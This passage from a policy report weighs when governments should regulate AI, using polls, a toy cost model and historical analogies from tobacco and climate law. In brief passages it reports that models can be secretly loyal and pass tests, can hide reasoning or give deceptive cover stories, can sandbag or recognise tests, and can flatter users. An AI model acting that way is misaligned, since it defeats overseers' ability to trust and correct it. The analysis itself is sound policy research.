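These three cases are famous because they went badly, so we can't use them to estimate how often early rules fail. Early regulation of genetic engineering went better. Scientists paused some experiments in 1974, and the US National Institutes of Health issued strict guidelines in 1976. When the feared accidents did not happen, the agency relaxed the guidelines over the next few years. It could do so easily because it had written them and did not need Congress to change a statute.

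### Whether political will grows with time

A more hopeful argument for waiting is that people respond to dangers once they can see them. In 2023 AI had done little visible harm, yet President Biden ordered developers to report on their largest models, Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety, and leading researchers signed a statement about the risk of extinction. Some optimists concluded that governments would tighten the rules as AI became more powerful. If they are right, campaigners should spend less effort on getting AI regulated and more on making the rules good.

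President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Seventeen months later, his administration stopped the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. Optimists were right that governments would respond to new capabilities, but the rules have not tightened steadily as they expected.

Most Americans now want more regulation of AI. In an October survey by the University of Southern California, 76% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, as did 73% of people who use AI every day (Millman, 2026, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*). *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Navigator Research, 2026) reports that 66% wanted more regulation, up six points since December 2025, and 12% wanted less. A September poll for the Associated Press found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most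 adults think AI is developing too fast*).

| Source | View | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millman | Government does too little to regulate AI | 76% | 86% | 68% |
| Navigator Research | Want more regulation of AI | 66% | 74% | 61% |
| Labow | AI is developing too fast | 64% | 76% | 54% |

Salience, or how much attention voters and politicians give an issue, has risen even faster. In December 2025, 7% of Americans put AI among the five issues they most wanted the president and Congress to work on. By October 2026, according to Navigator Research, the share was 21%, about the same as for crime or taxes. Inflation was at 61%, so a politician who ignores AI would probably lose few votes.

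Public attention to AI may not last. The economist Anthony Downs described in 1972 how the public discovers a problem with alarm, learns what solving it would require and gradually loses interest. But he also noticed that the agencies and programmes people set up during the alarm usually survive. If attention to AI follows this pattern, campaigners have a reason to use it to build institutions before it fades.

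Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* compares opponents of AI to the scribes who lost work to the printing press and to the opponents of the industrial revolution. Neither group stopped the machines, but Britain did eventually regulate its factories. In 1833, about two decades after the Luddites smashed machinery, Parliament banned textile mills from employing most children under nine, too late to protect a generation of children.

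The parties could also divide over AI. Majorities of both want more regulation, but support is 13 to 22 points higher among Democrats on the questions in the table. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found in September that Democrats had a significant advantage. Labow's figures for the same month show a near tie: 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% thought neither party would do a good job. Neither party clearly leads on the issue yet, but that could change fast. Cochrane himself observes that the parties swapped positions on vaccines when the presidency changed hands.

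Support for "more regulation" also doesn't show which regulation people want. Before the midterm elections, Leicht told the ChinaTalk podcast that politicians would probably keep quiet about AI until they saw the results, then feel they had to act in 2027. But Leicht doubts that catastrophic risks will become a major political issue. Job losses make news every week, while an accident frightening enough to change minds about superintelligence might already be a catastrophe.

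A government under pressure about jobs could restrict how businesses use AI while leaving developers free to build stronger models for their own use. That might satisfy voters, but the risks that worry people like Barnett would remain. Political will to regulate AI is likely to be greater in 2027 than in 2025, but much of it may produce rules that do little about superintelligence.

### Why the evidence may come too late

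Waiting for better evidence can make a strong measure less effective. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, compare AI to a pandemic. Closing borders works best early, when nobody knows how bad the disease is, and may achieve little once the disease is everywhere. Suppose 100 people are ill and cases double every three days. A government that waits 30 days for better data will have more than 100,000 cases.

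Some dangers from AI, such as copies of a published model, could spread like a pandemic. Others, such as the loss of jobs, will probably build up more slowly. Supporters of early action also sometimes overlook that most new diseases do not become pandemics, and a country that closed its borders for each one would do itself a lot of needless harm.

Institutions are bad at recognising rapid growth even when they have the figures. Winter and Bullock recall that the International Energy Agency, despite having plenty of data, kept predicting for over a decade that solar power would level off or decline. The industry kept growing by roughly 25% a year, enough to grow about ninefold in ten years.

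A government that isn't ready may also overreact. Leicht thinks this happened after Mythos. Nobody in the administration had built up the expertise for a small intervention, so officials made a large and intrusive one. They also designed their system around the danger that had frightened them. Giving defenders early access to a model makes sense for software flaws, because programmers can fix them before the model's release. It would do little against a model that could design new pathogens, since nobody could stockpile vaccines for all of them.

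### Preparing without regulating much

*Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock's essay of April 2026, tries to take both sides seriously. They would avoid heavy regulation for now while governments quickly learn how to regulate well. Their case depends on four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
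2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how best to handle them.
3. A technology this powerful, with both civilian and military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity to provide it.

Someone who rejects the first assumption has little reason to hurry. But Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect slow change and consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, recommend many of the same measures. They call these "no regret" policies because they would help however AI turns out. Examples include whistleblower protections, incident reports, early warning systems and more technical expertise in government. Agreement between people with such different forecasts is a good sign that the value of these measures doesn't depend on any one forecast.

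The two essays disagree about open models. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour releasing them, to encourage competition and help defenders, while admitting that this might make a superintelligence harder to control. They also want governments to be able to change course if AI develops differently from what they expect. But nobody can recall an open model after its release, so following their advice on this issue would remove some of the flexibility they want to keep.

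Winter and Bullock first propose that developers publish what they safely can and report more sensitive facts privately to the federal government. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule that would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months, but the government abandoned it after Trump revoked Biden's order. Winter and Bullock would then have auditors check whether companies' safety plans are adequate and whether the companies follow them.

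Existing whistleblower protections have gaps that Congress could close. SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks, so an engineer who noticed something alarming might not qualify. Winter and Bullock argue that federal law should also protect people who report a serious danger when nobody has broken a law. For example, releasing a model as good at hacking as Mythos without warning would probably have been legal.

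The essay emphasizes hiring most. Companies can pay AI experts many times a government salary, and US government hiring is slow. Britain's AI Security Institute gets about ten times as much money as its American counterpart, and Winter and Bullock think even the British amount is far too little. They suggest a reserve corps of private experts whom the government could call up in an emergency. They also propose better testing, stronger security against model theft, and definitions that an agency can update without a new law. Congress, in their view, should not override state AI laws until it has a federal approach to replace them.

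The word "radical" refers to how much they would spend. If AI might transform the world within a decade, they argue, governments should accept almost any financial cost to handle it better, even if there is a 95% chance of wasting the money. They are less willing to slow innovation, because they expect new technology to do more good than harm in the long run. That is a reasonable guess about technology in general, but someone who thinks AI has a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe could use the same reasoning to justify slowing it down.

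The argument about spending also doesn't help a foundation that, unlike a treasury, can fund only one project. Its best reason to work on preparation is that preparation meets little opposition. Winter and Bullock note that no AI company objected to the basic idea of the Biden-era reporting rule. Persuading Congress to pay for more testing staff still takes work, but the world's richest companies are less likely to spend money opposing it.

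The main objection to preparation is that it doesn't restrain companies by itself. A company could submit every report, cooperate with every auditor and still train a dangerous model. Winter and Bullock concede that preparation may stop being enough if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing. They don't say what evidence would show that this has happened, or who would decide.

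They also deliberately left out some of the strongest powers. Expanding emergency laws such as the Defense Production Act would let a president act quickly against a dangerous model, but it would also help a president punish a company for political reasons, which is a plausible worry after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Without such powers, the package would give a government much more information but only slightly more power.

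One way to connect preparation to action is for a legislature to pass an if-then rule now that applies only after some trigger, such as a model reaching a certain score on a hacking test. Winter and Bullock suggest such rules. In *A Moving Target*, Leicht argues that the trigger would be either too vague for companies to plan around or so precise that they could game it, for example by getting a model to do badly on the test. Politicians also get little credit for a law that may do nothing for years.

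The events of June 2026 make this objection less damaging than it was in April. Officials stopped Anthropic's release without any new law or trigger. They seemed to lack the knowledge to judge whether the danger was real, which preparation could supply. But the export controls they used might not cover a model that a company kept for its own American researchers, so preparation also has to include some legal power over unreleased models.

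### A simple model of when to act

A simple model, invented for this report, illustrates how these considerations combine. AI is dangerous with probability p, in which case it will do harm H. Early rules cost C1 and avert a share e1 of the harm. Late rules cost C2 and avert a larger share, e2, because people know more by then. A government adopts late rules only if the danger proves real, and it can do so only if the window is still open, which has probability w.

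A government that acts early pays C1 whatever happens and still suffers the harm that its rules fail to prevent. Its expected loss is C1 + p(1 − e1)H. A government that waits has an expected loss of p(1 − w·e2)H + p·w·C2. Acting early is better when:

p(e1 − w·e2)H > C1 − p·w·C2

Suppose p is 0.1, H is 1,000, e1 is 0.3, e2 is 0.6, C1 is 10 and C2 is 20. Acting early then costs 80 in total, and waiting costs 100 − 58w. The two are equal when w, the probability that the window stays open, is about 0.34. Below that, waiting costs more (82.6 at w = 0.3, for example), so a government should act early even though late rules would work twice as well.

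Preparation is another option. If spending 2 on staff, information and legal powers raises w from 0.3 to 0.7, the total loss falls to 61.4. Preparation beats plain waiting even if it raises w by only about 3.5 percentage points, and it beats early rules if it raises w to at least 0.38.

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to this exercise. They argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no reliable theory to calculate from. Forecasters' estimates differ by a factor of ten or more. One response is to check whether the ranking stays the same if the probability is much lower.

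| Policy | Loss if p = 0.1 | Loss if p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Never act | 100 | 10 |
| Early rules only | 80 | 17 |
| Wait, with w = 0.3 | 82.6 | 8.3 |
| Prepare, raising w to 0.7 | 61.4 | 7.9 |
| Prepare and adopt early rules | 54 | 16.2 |

The case for early rules depends heavily on p. When p falls to 0.01, they are worse than doing nothing. Preparation remains slightly better than waiting, although that would reverse if p were lower or preparation were more expensive. Because the numbers are invented, the table can't prove that preparation is best, but it does show why people who disagree about the danger can agree more easily on inexpensive preparation than on expensive rules.

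The result also depends on governments using what they have prepared. The probability w covers everything needed for late rules to take effect, including the politics. If a government spends 2 on preparation and then never acts, its loss is 102, which is worse than if it had done nothing. The model also makes late rules look better than they are by assuming that officials will eventually know for certain whether AI is dangerous. In practice, they might regulate a harmless technology or miss a dangerous one.

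The table's last row combines preparation with early rules. It assumes that late rules would avert 60% of the harm remaining after the early rules, and that the early rules would not affect the window. Ball would question the second assumption, because a bad early law could make a good later one harder to pass. With p at 0.1, the combination stays better than preparation alone unless the early rules cut w from 0.7 to below about 0.52. A duty to report incidents seems unlikely to lower w that much, but a licensing system designed around the wrong technology might.

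## Which problems must be settled early and which can be left

The model of when to act treats AI as one danger with one window for action, but a government faces many problems, and some can wait longer than others. It might need rules on who controls the most powerful AI models years before it needs rules on asteroid mining.

### When work on a distant risk does most good

Existential risks are threats to humanity's survival or its long-term future. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord asks whether an hour of work on them does more good now or later. He begins with a reason to wait, which he calls nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what it will look like or what would help.

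Other things being equal, work done later is worth more, because people know more about what needs doing. A researcher who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer might then learn that AI was not the biggest threat, that she had picked the wrong part of the problem, or that other AI researchers would have done the work anyway.

But work on changing course and building capacity is best done early. A movement that is training the wrong kind of specialist wastes less if it notices in the second year than in the tenth. A degree is worth more at 22 than at 60 because the graduate has longer to use it, and an organisation that gains political influence early can likewise use it for longer.

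Early work can also make a field grow. Ord thought an hour of recruiting might produce a hundred hours of work later. He added that growth slows once the most interested people have joined, and that a movement may lose its values or collapse if it grows too fast. Finally, some research has to be done in stages, each finished before the next can begin. Ord was least sure that this was a reason to start early, because examples from business suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

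Ord concluded that people should do general work early and specific work late. Money, influence and trained staff can go to whatever turns out to matter, so they lose less of their value when people fail to foresee what that will be. He guessed that specific research might be worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much in 2014 as later. Together, those guesses imply a hundredfold difference. He made an exception for early research that shows whether a risk is real or makes a subject respectable enough to attract other researchers.

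The size of the difference depends on how much time is left. In 2014, Ord relied on a survey in which the median expert gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, 26 years later. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, published in 2026, his own median was 2038 for AI that doubled the pace of science and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. A movement growing by 20% a year would be about 114 times as large after 26 years, but only nine times after 12 and less than twice after three. So growth now has less time to compound than it did in 2014, and specific work is less likely to be misdirected.

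Ord is very unsure when transformative AI will arrive. His 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years, so he wants some people to prepare for it arriving soon and others to take on slow projects. A book, for instance, might need five years to have much effect. He thinks there is about a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives within those five years, which leaves the book with roughly 80% of the value it would otherwise have had.

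The 2014 essay is more useful for choosing what kind of work to do early than for choosing which problems to work on. It also assumes that humans will do the later work. If a superintelligence could do that work far better, the case for leaving problems until later would be much stronger.

### What a superintelligent adviser could take over

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) responds to a sceptic who thinks people should leave almost everything until later. The sceptic argues that if a superintelligence has goals that conflict with ours, it will take over and a space treaty won't matter. If it is aligned, meaning that it does what people intend, it can help them write a much better treaty than they could write now. The sceptic concludes that alignment is the only problem worth working on now.

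MacAskill and Moorhouse, of the research group Forethought, accept this argument for some problems. If AI is about to speed up drug discovery enormously, a chemist who searches for drugs by hand will make a difference only until that happens. They would also mostly leave nanotechnology for later, although they want a few people to become experts in it now.

The argument for waiting fails for problems that arise before there is a superintelligence to consult. For example, someone could use a moderately capable AI to seize a government. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this would be easier than an AI seizing power on its own, because some people already have an army or a large company. If they succeeded, asking a later superintelligence to restore democracy wouldn't help, because the same people would control it.

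It also fails when the chance to act disappears. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI research to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade, while people would still negotiate and vote at human speed. At ten times the pace, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that having to decide within 24 hours would have led to a much riskier course. Even excellent advice might not have helped much if the president had only had 20 minutes to hear it.

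Some decisions determine who gets a superintelligence's advice and what that advice is like. A superintelligence could be available to everyone, or only to a president and a few executives. It could challenge its users' opinions or flatter them. People cannot leave these decisions to the superintelligence, because the decisions affect which superintelligence they will have.

| Problem | What waiting could lose | What can probably wait |
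|---|---|---|
| Control of a developer's most capable models | The chance to agree on limits before anyone knows who would gain from having none | Detailed rules for sharing the benefits |
| Security of model weights | Control of any model that a thief copies in the meantime | Defences against particular attacks |
| Legal status of AI systems | Reliable evidence about whether they can suffer | Whether they may vote |
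| Resources in space | Influence over the next treaty | How to divide up other star systems |

### Who may control the most capable models

A government has the most to lose by waiting to decide who may control a frontier developer's best models. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out that even dictators need soldiers and officials, who can refuse to help. A leader who replaced them with obedient AI systems would not need their cooperation. A developer's chief executive could also order such systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive, and that generation could pass that loyalty on to its successors. Years later, an army might buy robots that passed every test but still obeyed the executive.

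Protections against AI-assisted coups have to exist before AI is good enough to help with one. Forethought recommends training models to refuse to help, auditing them for secret loyalties and giving several independent groups access to the best capabilities. It concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but removing them would at least give others some warning.

Agreement is also easier while nobody knows who will win. Suppose two rivals each have a 50% chance of gaining all the power, and each values a share of power at its square root, so the first half is worth much more to them than the second. Without a deal, each can expect a value of 0.5. If they agree that the loser will get 20%, each can expect about 0.67. But a rival that thinks its chance of winning is above about 81% does better without the deal, and one that has already won loses by keeping its promise.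 The chance to agree could therefore disappear before a superintelligence exists, once one side is confident enough of winning.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use this argument for a deal between the United States and China, and admit that either country would find it very hard to make such a promise believable. Courts in a democracy can enforce a promise, so a domestic law looks like the better place to start. For example, a legislature could require that no single person be able to change a model's training without another department's approval.

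Anthropic and OpenAI now need government approval for the partners who get early access to certain models, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). The White House calls this voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. A temporary arrangement like this can become permanent because nobody replaces it.

A law would also have to cover the government's own use of AI. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that government contracts often forbid companies from keeping any data, so a company might never learn that an agency was misusing its model.

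### Keeping the weights secure

If a thief copies a model's weights, the developer cannot undo the theft, and the thief could remove the model's safeguards. A superintelligence might later design excellent security for its successors, but the stolen model would still be in circulation. Guarded data centres take time to build and staff, so developers need to start before they have a model whose theft would be disastrous.

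Ord's advice is useful here because some security work will become obsolete. A company may spend a year perfecting a defence against one kind of attack, only for a new model to get past it in an afternoon. Skilled staff, secure buildings and the authority to inspect them will still be useful against attacks nobody has thought of yet.

Forethought wants the security around model weights to be "robust against senior executives" as well as foreign spies. Weight security is therefore partly a question of who controls the company, because an executive who can copy the weights without anyone else's help can get around any rule about who may use the model.

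Better security can also concentrate power, since it leaves fewer people in charge of the models. MacAskill and Moorhouse want to spread data centres across democratic countries and keep frontier AI available to many groups, but every additional site that holds the weights gives thieves another target. A developer can partly avoid this conflict by letting many people use a model without giving them its weights.

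### The legal status of AI systems

Nobody knows whether AI systems can be conscious or how to find out. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect companies to face conflicting pressures, with customers wanting companions that seem to have feelings and owners preferring systems that are content to work for nothing. A company could train a model to deny having feelings whether or not it has any.

Waiting would make it harder to find out whether AI systems can suffer, and to protect them if they can. If companies spend ten years training models to give convenient answers, asking the models will reveal very little. There could also be billions of these systems by then, and businesses that depend on their unpaid work would oppose any change. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with factory farming, where farmers breed chickens to grow as fast as possible.

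Granting AI systems rights too early could be just as hard to undo. If every copy of an AI system had a vote, its owner could win an election by making more copies. The right to own property might make an AI system less likely to seize power, because the system could get some of what it wanted legally. But that right might also let a hostile system acquire money that would make seizing power easier.

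Because so much is unknown, MacAskill and Moorhouse put research first. They also suggest minimum standards, such as requiring that any AI system capable of feeling be able to state its interests accurately. Legislatures could wait until much later to decide whether AI systems can vote or become citizens, but they can't put off deciding who pays when an AI agent causes harm, because companies are already selling agents and courts will start to settle the question case by case.

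### Who gets what in space

Decisions about space resources may be hard to postpone, even though nobody is about to settle another star system. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about what happens once AI makes rapid expansion possible. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so a country or company that built enough industry in space could become far richer than everyone on Earth without attacking anybody. They also think star systems would be easy to defend, so whoever arrived first might keep them for good.

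Their case for acting early is mostly about precedent. The last significant space agreement lasted almost 60 years with hardly any change. In March 2025, they expected major new agreements by about 2027. Rules on mining asteroids could influence later rules on much larger claims. Few people work on space law, so a small group of advocates might have a real effect.

They would put off dividing up the galaxy. One of their suggestions is an agreement that nobody sends settlement probes beyond the Solar System without wide international consent, which would give time to work out a fair division with a superintelligence's help. Another is a set of limits that takes effect once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of the Earth's. If the space economy then doubled every year and the Earth's stayed the same size, the two would be equal in under seven years, which would not leave long to prepare.

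I would leave this problem the longest of the four. A foundation might pay a lawyer to get a clause into a treaty that governments are already negotiating. If no negotiations are near, the money would probably do more good spent on securing model weights.

### Whether the advice will be good, and who will get it

The test assumes that superintelligent advice will be worth waiting for. In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord compared the answers of today's models to persuasive essays, because the models produce what the user will find convincing. He expects them to make at least one blatant error per hour of conversation. More capable models will make fewer obvious mistakes, but that doesn't mean they will be more honest. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that some of the most advanced internal models have hidden their reasoning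 or given a deceptive "cover story".

People can test some advice without trusting the adviser. A laboratory can check whether a new drug works, and hired hackers can attack a security system to see if it holds. No experiment can show whether an AI system deserves legal rights or how to share a galaxy fairly. An AI adviser would also have a stake in the question of rights. People would therefore find it hardest to notice bad advice on these legal and space questions, which seem the safest to leave for later.

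The public might not get the advice at all. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected companies to use their most advanced systems internally first. According to Mills, Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than those they have released, and people at both companies are debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. Any delay may be short. GPT-5.6 at first went only to approved customers, and the public can now buy stronger models. But if only a few executives and officials can consult a superintelligence, postponing a decision leaves it to them.

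*Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* argues that waiting for a superintelligence's advice cannot work even if alignment succeeds. If the superintelligence's values are fixed, people have to settle the moral questions before they build it. If its owners can change its values, the first person to control it could use it to take over the world. The essay therefore favours a global pause to allow more time for all of these problems, but it admits that a pause would be hard to achieve and might not be the best use of effort.

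A commenter replied that once alignment works, the remaining difficulty is an ordinary political struggle over whose values the system gets. The essay's author agreed with much of this but expected power-hungry people to win it. That risk is a good reason to put control of the models first, but a weaker reason to pause, unless people use the extra time to make the struggle fairer.

### Whether the test flatters its user

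People can usually find a reason why the problem they already work on cannot wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe ten groups of challenges and opportunities, and by their own test, eight of them need preparation now. They would mostly leave technologies such as nanotechnology, which few AI policy groups were planning to work on anyway. Because the test postpones so little, it is not much help to a foundation that can fund only one project.

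People with different aims also get different results from the test. *Aligned to whom?*, from the website for a book by two MIRI researchers, says world leaders should first decide whether to rush to build superintelligence, and leave the question of what to do with a safe one until later. MIRI already wants an international ban. Deciding in that order makes sense if superintelligence would probably kill everyone, but not if people will soon be able to control it and some of them would misuse it. The disagreement is mostly about how likely alignment is to succeed, which the test cannot settle.

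The foundation could ask its staff to name a project they like that fails the test. It could also ask them to say in advance what event would end the chance to act, and when they expect it. MacAskill and Moorhouse did this for space, so if there is no new agreement by 2028, there will be less reason to hurry.

Control of the models needs a similar marker. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing that the intelligence explosion has begun once AI does half the work of machine learning researchers. In August 2026, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's research and development. Leading work is slightly different from doing it, but anyone who wants limits on who controls these models should probably try to get them before that figure reaches 50%.

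## Whether modest rules lead to strong ones

Limiting who controls the best AI models would require a strong law, but governors and presidents have so far declined to approve rules that could stop or delay a model. Many campaigners therefore ask for weaker rules, hoping that a legislature that has made companies report accidents will later be more willing to make them stop a training run. Others who want the same strong rules think this approach could take too long.

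### Two predictions about small laws

The stepping-stone claim is that modest rules make strong ones more likely. A government can't enforce a limit on training unless it knows who is training what, and even a simple reporting law gives it some staff who know. Published tests and whistleblower protections make the public more likely to hear about a frightening event while there is still time to respond. A politician who has voted for one AI law without losing an election may find the next vote easier.

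The rival prediction is that modest rules reduce support for stronger ones. A senator who doesn't want to vote for licensing can point to the reporting law and ask why the country needs another. Campaigners also have limited time, and a year spent on a reporting bill can't be spent on a licensing bill. But supporting a modest bill sometimes takes very little effort away from a stronger one. An organisation could endorse California's SB 53 with a public letter, and no stronger bill was competing for its support, though writing the bill and lobbying for it took far more work.

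Both predictions could be right about the same law, which might teach officials a great deal while voters lost interest.

### What each modest rule could build

Someone who wants a ban on superintelligence can judge each modest rule by what it would contribute to one.

| Modest rule | How it could help a later strong rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on AI chips | Fewer countries near the frontier have to agree to restraint | Other countries have more reason to make their own chips |
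| A public standards body | Officials gain experience they could use to run a licensing system | Companies can ignore its advice |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | A later law could require a shutdown above a certain score | Models may recognise a test, and developers may train for it |
| Published safety frameworks | Outsiders can press companies to improve them | Companies may promise very little |
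| Notice of large training runs | Regulators learn whom a limit would affect | Notice alone restrains nobody |
| Whistleblower protection | Staff can reveal danger that a company is hiding | Someone has to notice the danger and speak up |
| Incident reports | Officials and voters see that the danger is real | A serious incident may come too late, or nobody may detect it |
| Security for model weights | Fewer competitors can catch up by stealing a model | Security that works is expensive, so the rule may not stay modest |

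Export controls look like the easiest of these to win, because people who want to slow AI and people who want to beat China can both support them. Chipmakers are the main powerful opponents. Yet the US government has cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, so even one determined industry can weaken a popular rule.

The standards body and the notices would mostly help a government that had already decided to act. Whistleblowers and incident reports might help persuade a government to act, which makes them valuable to anyone who thinks political will is the main obstacle. But they depend on luck, since a company could go from minor incidents to a catastrophe with nothing in between.

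Some advocates of a ban conclude that modest rules are good and deserve public support, but that any extra effort should go to strong ones. None of the rules in the table would by itself stop a company from training a dangerous model, and superintelligence might arrive before the later steps. The advocates admit that this argument isn't conclusive and that a person's job may decide which rules to work on, since a lawyer in a statehouse can improve a reporting bill this month but can't negotiate a treaty.

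How good this advice is depends on whether a modest law raises or lowers the chance of a strong one, and by how much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year's campaign would raise either the chance of a reporting law by 20 percentage points or the chance of a licensing law by 0.3 points. If a reporting law makes licensing two points more likely, campaigning for it adds 0.4 points to the chance of licensing, which is more than campaigning for licensing directly would add. If a reporting law makes licensing two points less likely, the same campaign lowers the chance of licensing by 0.4 points.

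### Small requests and large ones

Psychologists have tested a small-scale version of the stepping-stone claim since the 1960s. In one experiment, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly road-safety sign in their front gardens. Of those first asked to display a tiny sign about safe driving, 76% agreed, compared with 17% of those who had received no earlier request. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door effect.

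Later results were much weaker. In 1983 Arthur Beaman and colleagues pooled the results of fifteen years of these experiments in a meta-analysis. The evidence was mixed, and in some experiments the small request made people less likely to agree to the large one.

*Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, a 1984 meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.17, even under the best conditions, between receiving a small request first and agreeing to a larger one later. If half of all participants agreed to the large request, that would mean roughly 58% of those who had received the small request first agreed, compared with 42% of the rest. The effect appeared only when the request was for a good cause.

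The same meta-analysis examined the opposite tactic, called door-in-the-face, in which someone asks for far too much, gets refused and then asks for less. It worked about as well, with a correlation of 0.15, but only when the smaller request followed quickly.

The results may be mixed partly because a small request sets off several reactions at once. Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, lists among them a wish to be consistent, but also reactance, the urge to resist when someone seems to be pushing. A company that has accepted one reporting rule might accept another for the sake of its reputation, or it might resist because it decides that the regulators will never be satisfied.

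These experiments differ greatly from legislation. In *To comply or not comply*, for example, researchers telephoned people and asked them to answer either eight questions or fifty, and a second caller then asked them to answer thirty. No lobbyists urged them to refuse, and the same person answered both calls, whereas a legislature may have new members by the time a stronger bill arrives. The research is therefore a poor guide to what Congress will do, but it does show that agreeing to a small request doesn't reliably lead people to agree to a large one, even under these easier conditions.

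### Tobacco laws in cities and states

Smoking laws are more relevant to this question. In *Bottom-Up Federalism*, Shipan and Volden (2006) studied whether city antismoking laws made state laws more likely. They covered all 50 states and every city with more than 50,000 people from 1975 to 2000. They looked at limits on smoking in government buildings, limits on smoking in restaurants, and bans on selling cigarettes outside their original packs.

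City laws could have a snowball effect, in which state politicians copy a policy that has worked locally. They could also act as a pressure valve, because the people who most want a smoking law tend to live in the cities that pass one and may stop pressing the state once they have it.

Shipan and Volden found no clear effect on average, because the two tendencies roughly cancelled out. City laws made a state law more likely where legislators had good salaries, large staffs and long sessions, and less likely where legislators were part-time and had little help. The pressure valve effect was stronger in just over half of the states, and the two effects were nearly balanced in about a third.

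The effect of city laws also depended on the strength of health groups. In states where health groups were among the ten most influential lobbies, each additional 1% of the population covered by city laws raised the odds of a state law by just over 2%. Where health groups were weak, the same increase lowered the odds by more than 3%.

This is fairly good news for AI laws in California and New York, which have two of the most professional legislatures in the country. Congress also has plenty of staff. But AI safety groups are small compared with the companies they want to regulate. In tobacco policy, when advocates were similarly outmatched, local laws tended to reduce the pressure for state ones.

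States also copied each other. For a state with four neighbours, each neighbour with a smoking law raised the state's odds of adopting one in a given year by 59%. That pattern fits the spread of AI transparency laws from California to New York and Illinois, though these states aren't neighbours and might have acted anyway as public concern grew.

The study measured whether a rule spread to a higher level of government, not whether it became stricter. The history of cigarette labels is better evidence on strictness, and it is mixed. In 1965 Congress required a mild health warning on packets. The law also protected the industry. It barred states from requiring any other warning on packets, and tobacco companies later argued in court that the label had given smokers fair warning. But the law did not stop Congress from banning cigarette advertising on radio and television in 1970.

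### Climate policy and the search for allies

People who study climate policy have a more specific theory of how early steps help. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) explains that the first step is in some ways the hardest, because powerful industries oppose it and few organised groups support it. Early policies should therefore create supporters. A subsidy for solar panels, for example, can give thousands of installers a reason to lobby for the next law.

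The order of events often fits this theory. *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters* (Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff, 2022) studied the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters, and found a consistent pattern in which other climate policies preceded a price on carbon. That doesn't prove that the early policies caused the later ones. A country whose voters care more about the climate each year will tend to pass easy laws first and hard ones afterwards, even if the easy ones don't help the hard ones pass.

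Experiments on public opinion have produced conflicting results. Montfort et al. (2023) found in an experiment with Swiss voters that putting policies in the right order can raise support for ambitious ones. But *Public support for more ambitious climate policies*, an experiment with a representative sample of Germans, found that moving from existing policies to more ambitious ones generally reduced support, especially when the change centred on a higher carbon price.

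Early steps may also leave the hardest part still to be done. *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization* (Luo, Peng and colleagues) uses a model of the US economy to compare starting with subsidies and starting with penalties. In the model, a government that began with subsidies still needed penalties of similar size later. *Policy Sequencing toward Decarbonization* (Meckling, Sterner and Wagner, 2017) adds that early policies can be politically effective but still let companies make excessive profits or lock a country into the wrong approach.

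Most modest AI rules would create few allies of this kind. A company can comply with a reporting law using its existing staff, and nobody outside the company earns a living from it. But when Illinois begins to require audits in 2028, auditing firms will have a reason to lobby other states for the same rule. A chip-tracking law would give makers of tracking devices a similar reason to lobby.

Even these allies might not support a ban on frontier training. Solar installers can hope to replace the coal industry, but auditors earn more as AI companies grow and would lose customers if governments halted training. The climate comparison therefore supports modest rules as a route to licensing and inspections more than as a route to a ban.

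### Whether light measures take the pressure off

Researchers have also tested whether small climate measures reduce support for large ones. In an American experiment, 70% of participants supported a carbon tax when it was the only option. Support fell to 55% when participants could also choose to enrol households automatically in green energy plans. In a later experiment, telling people how little the automatic plans would achieve restored support for the tax without making people like the plans any less.

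The effect doesn't always appear. In *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with about 1,200 people in Iran and Australia. They showed some participants mostly or only lifestyle changes, such as choosing a renewable electricity plan, and showed others government policies. Participants supported government action just as strongly whichever they had seen.

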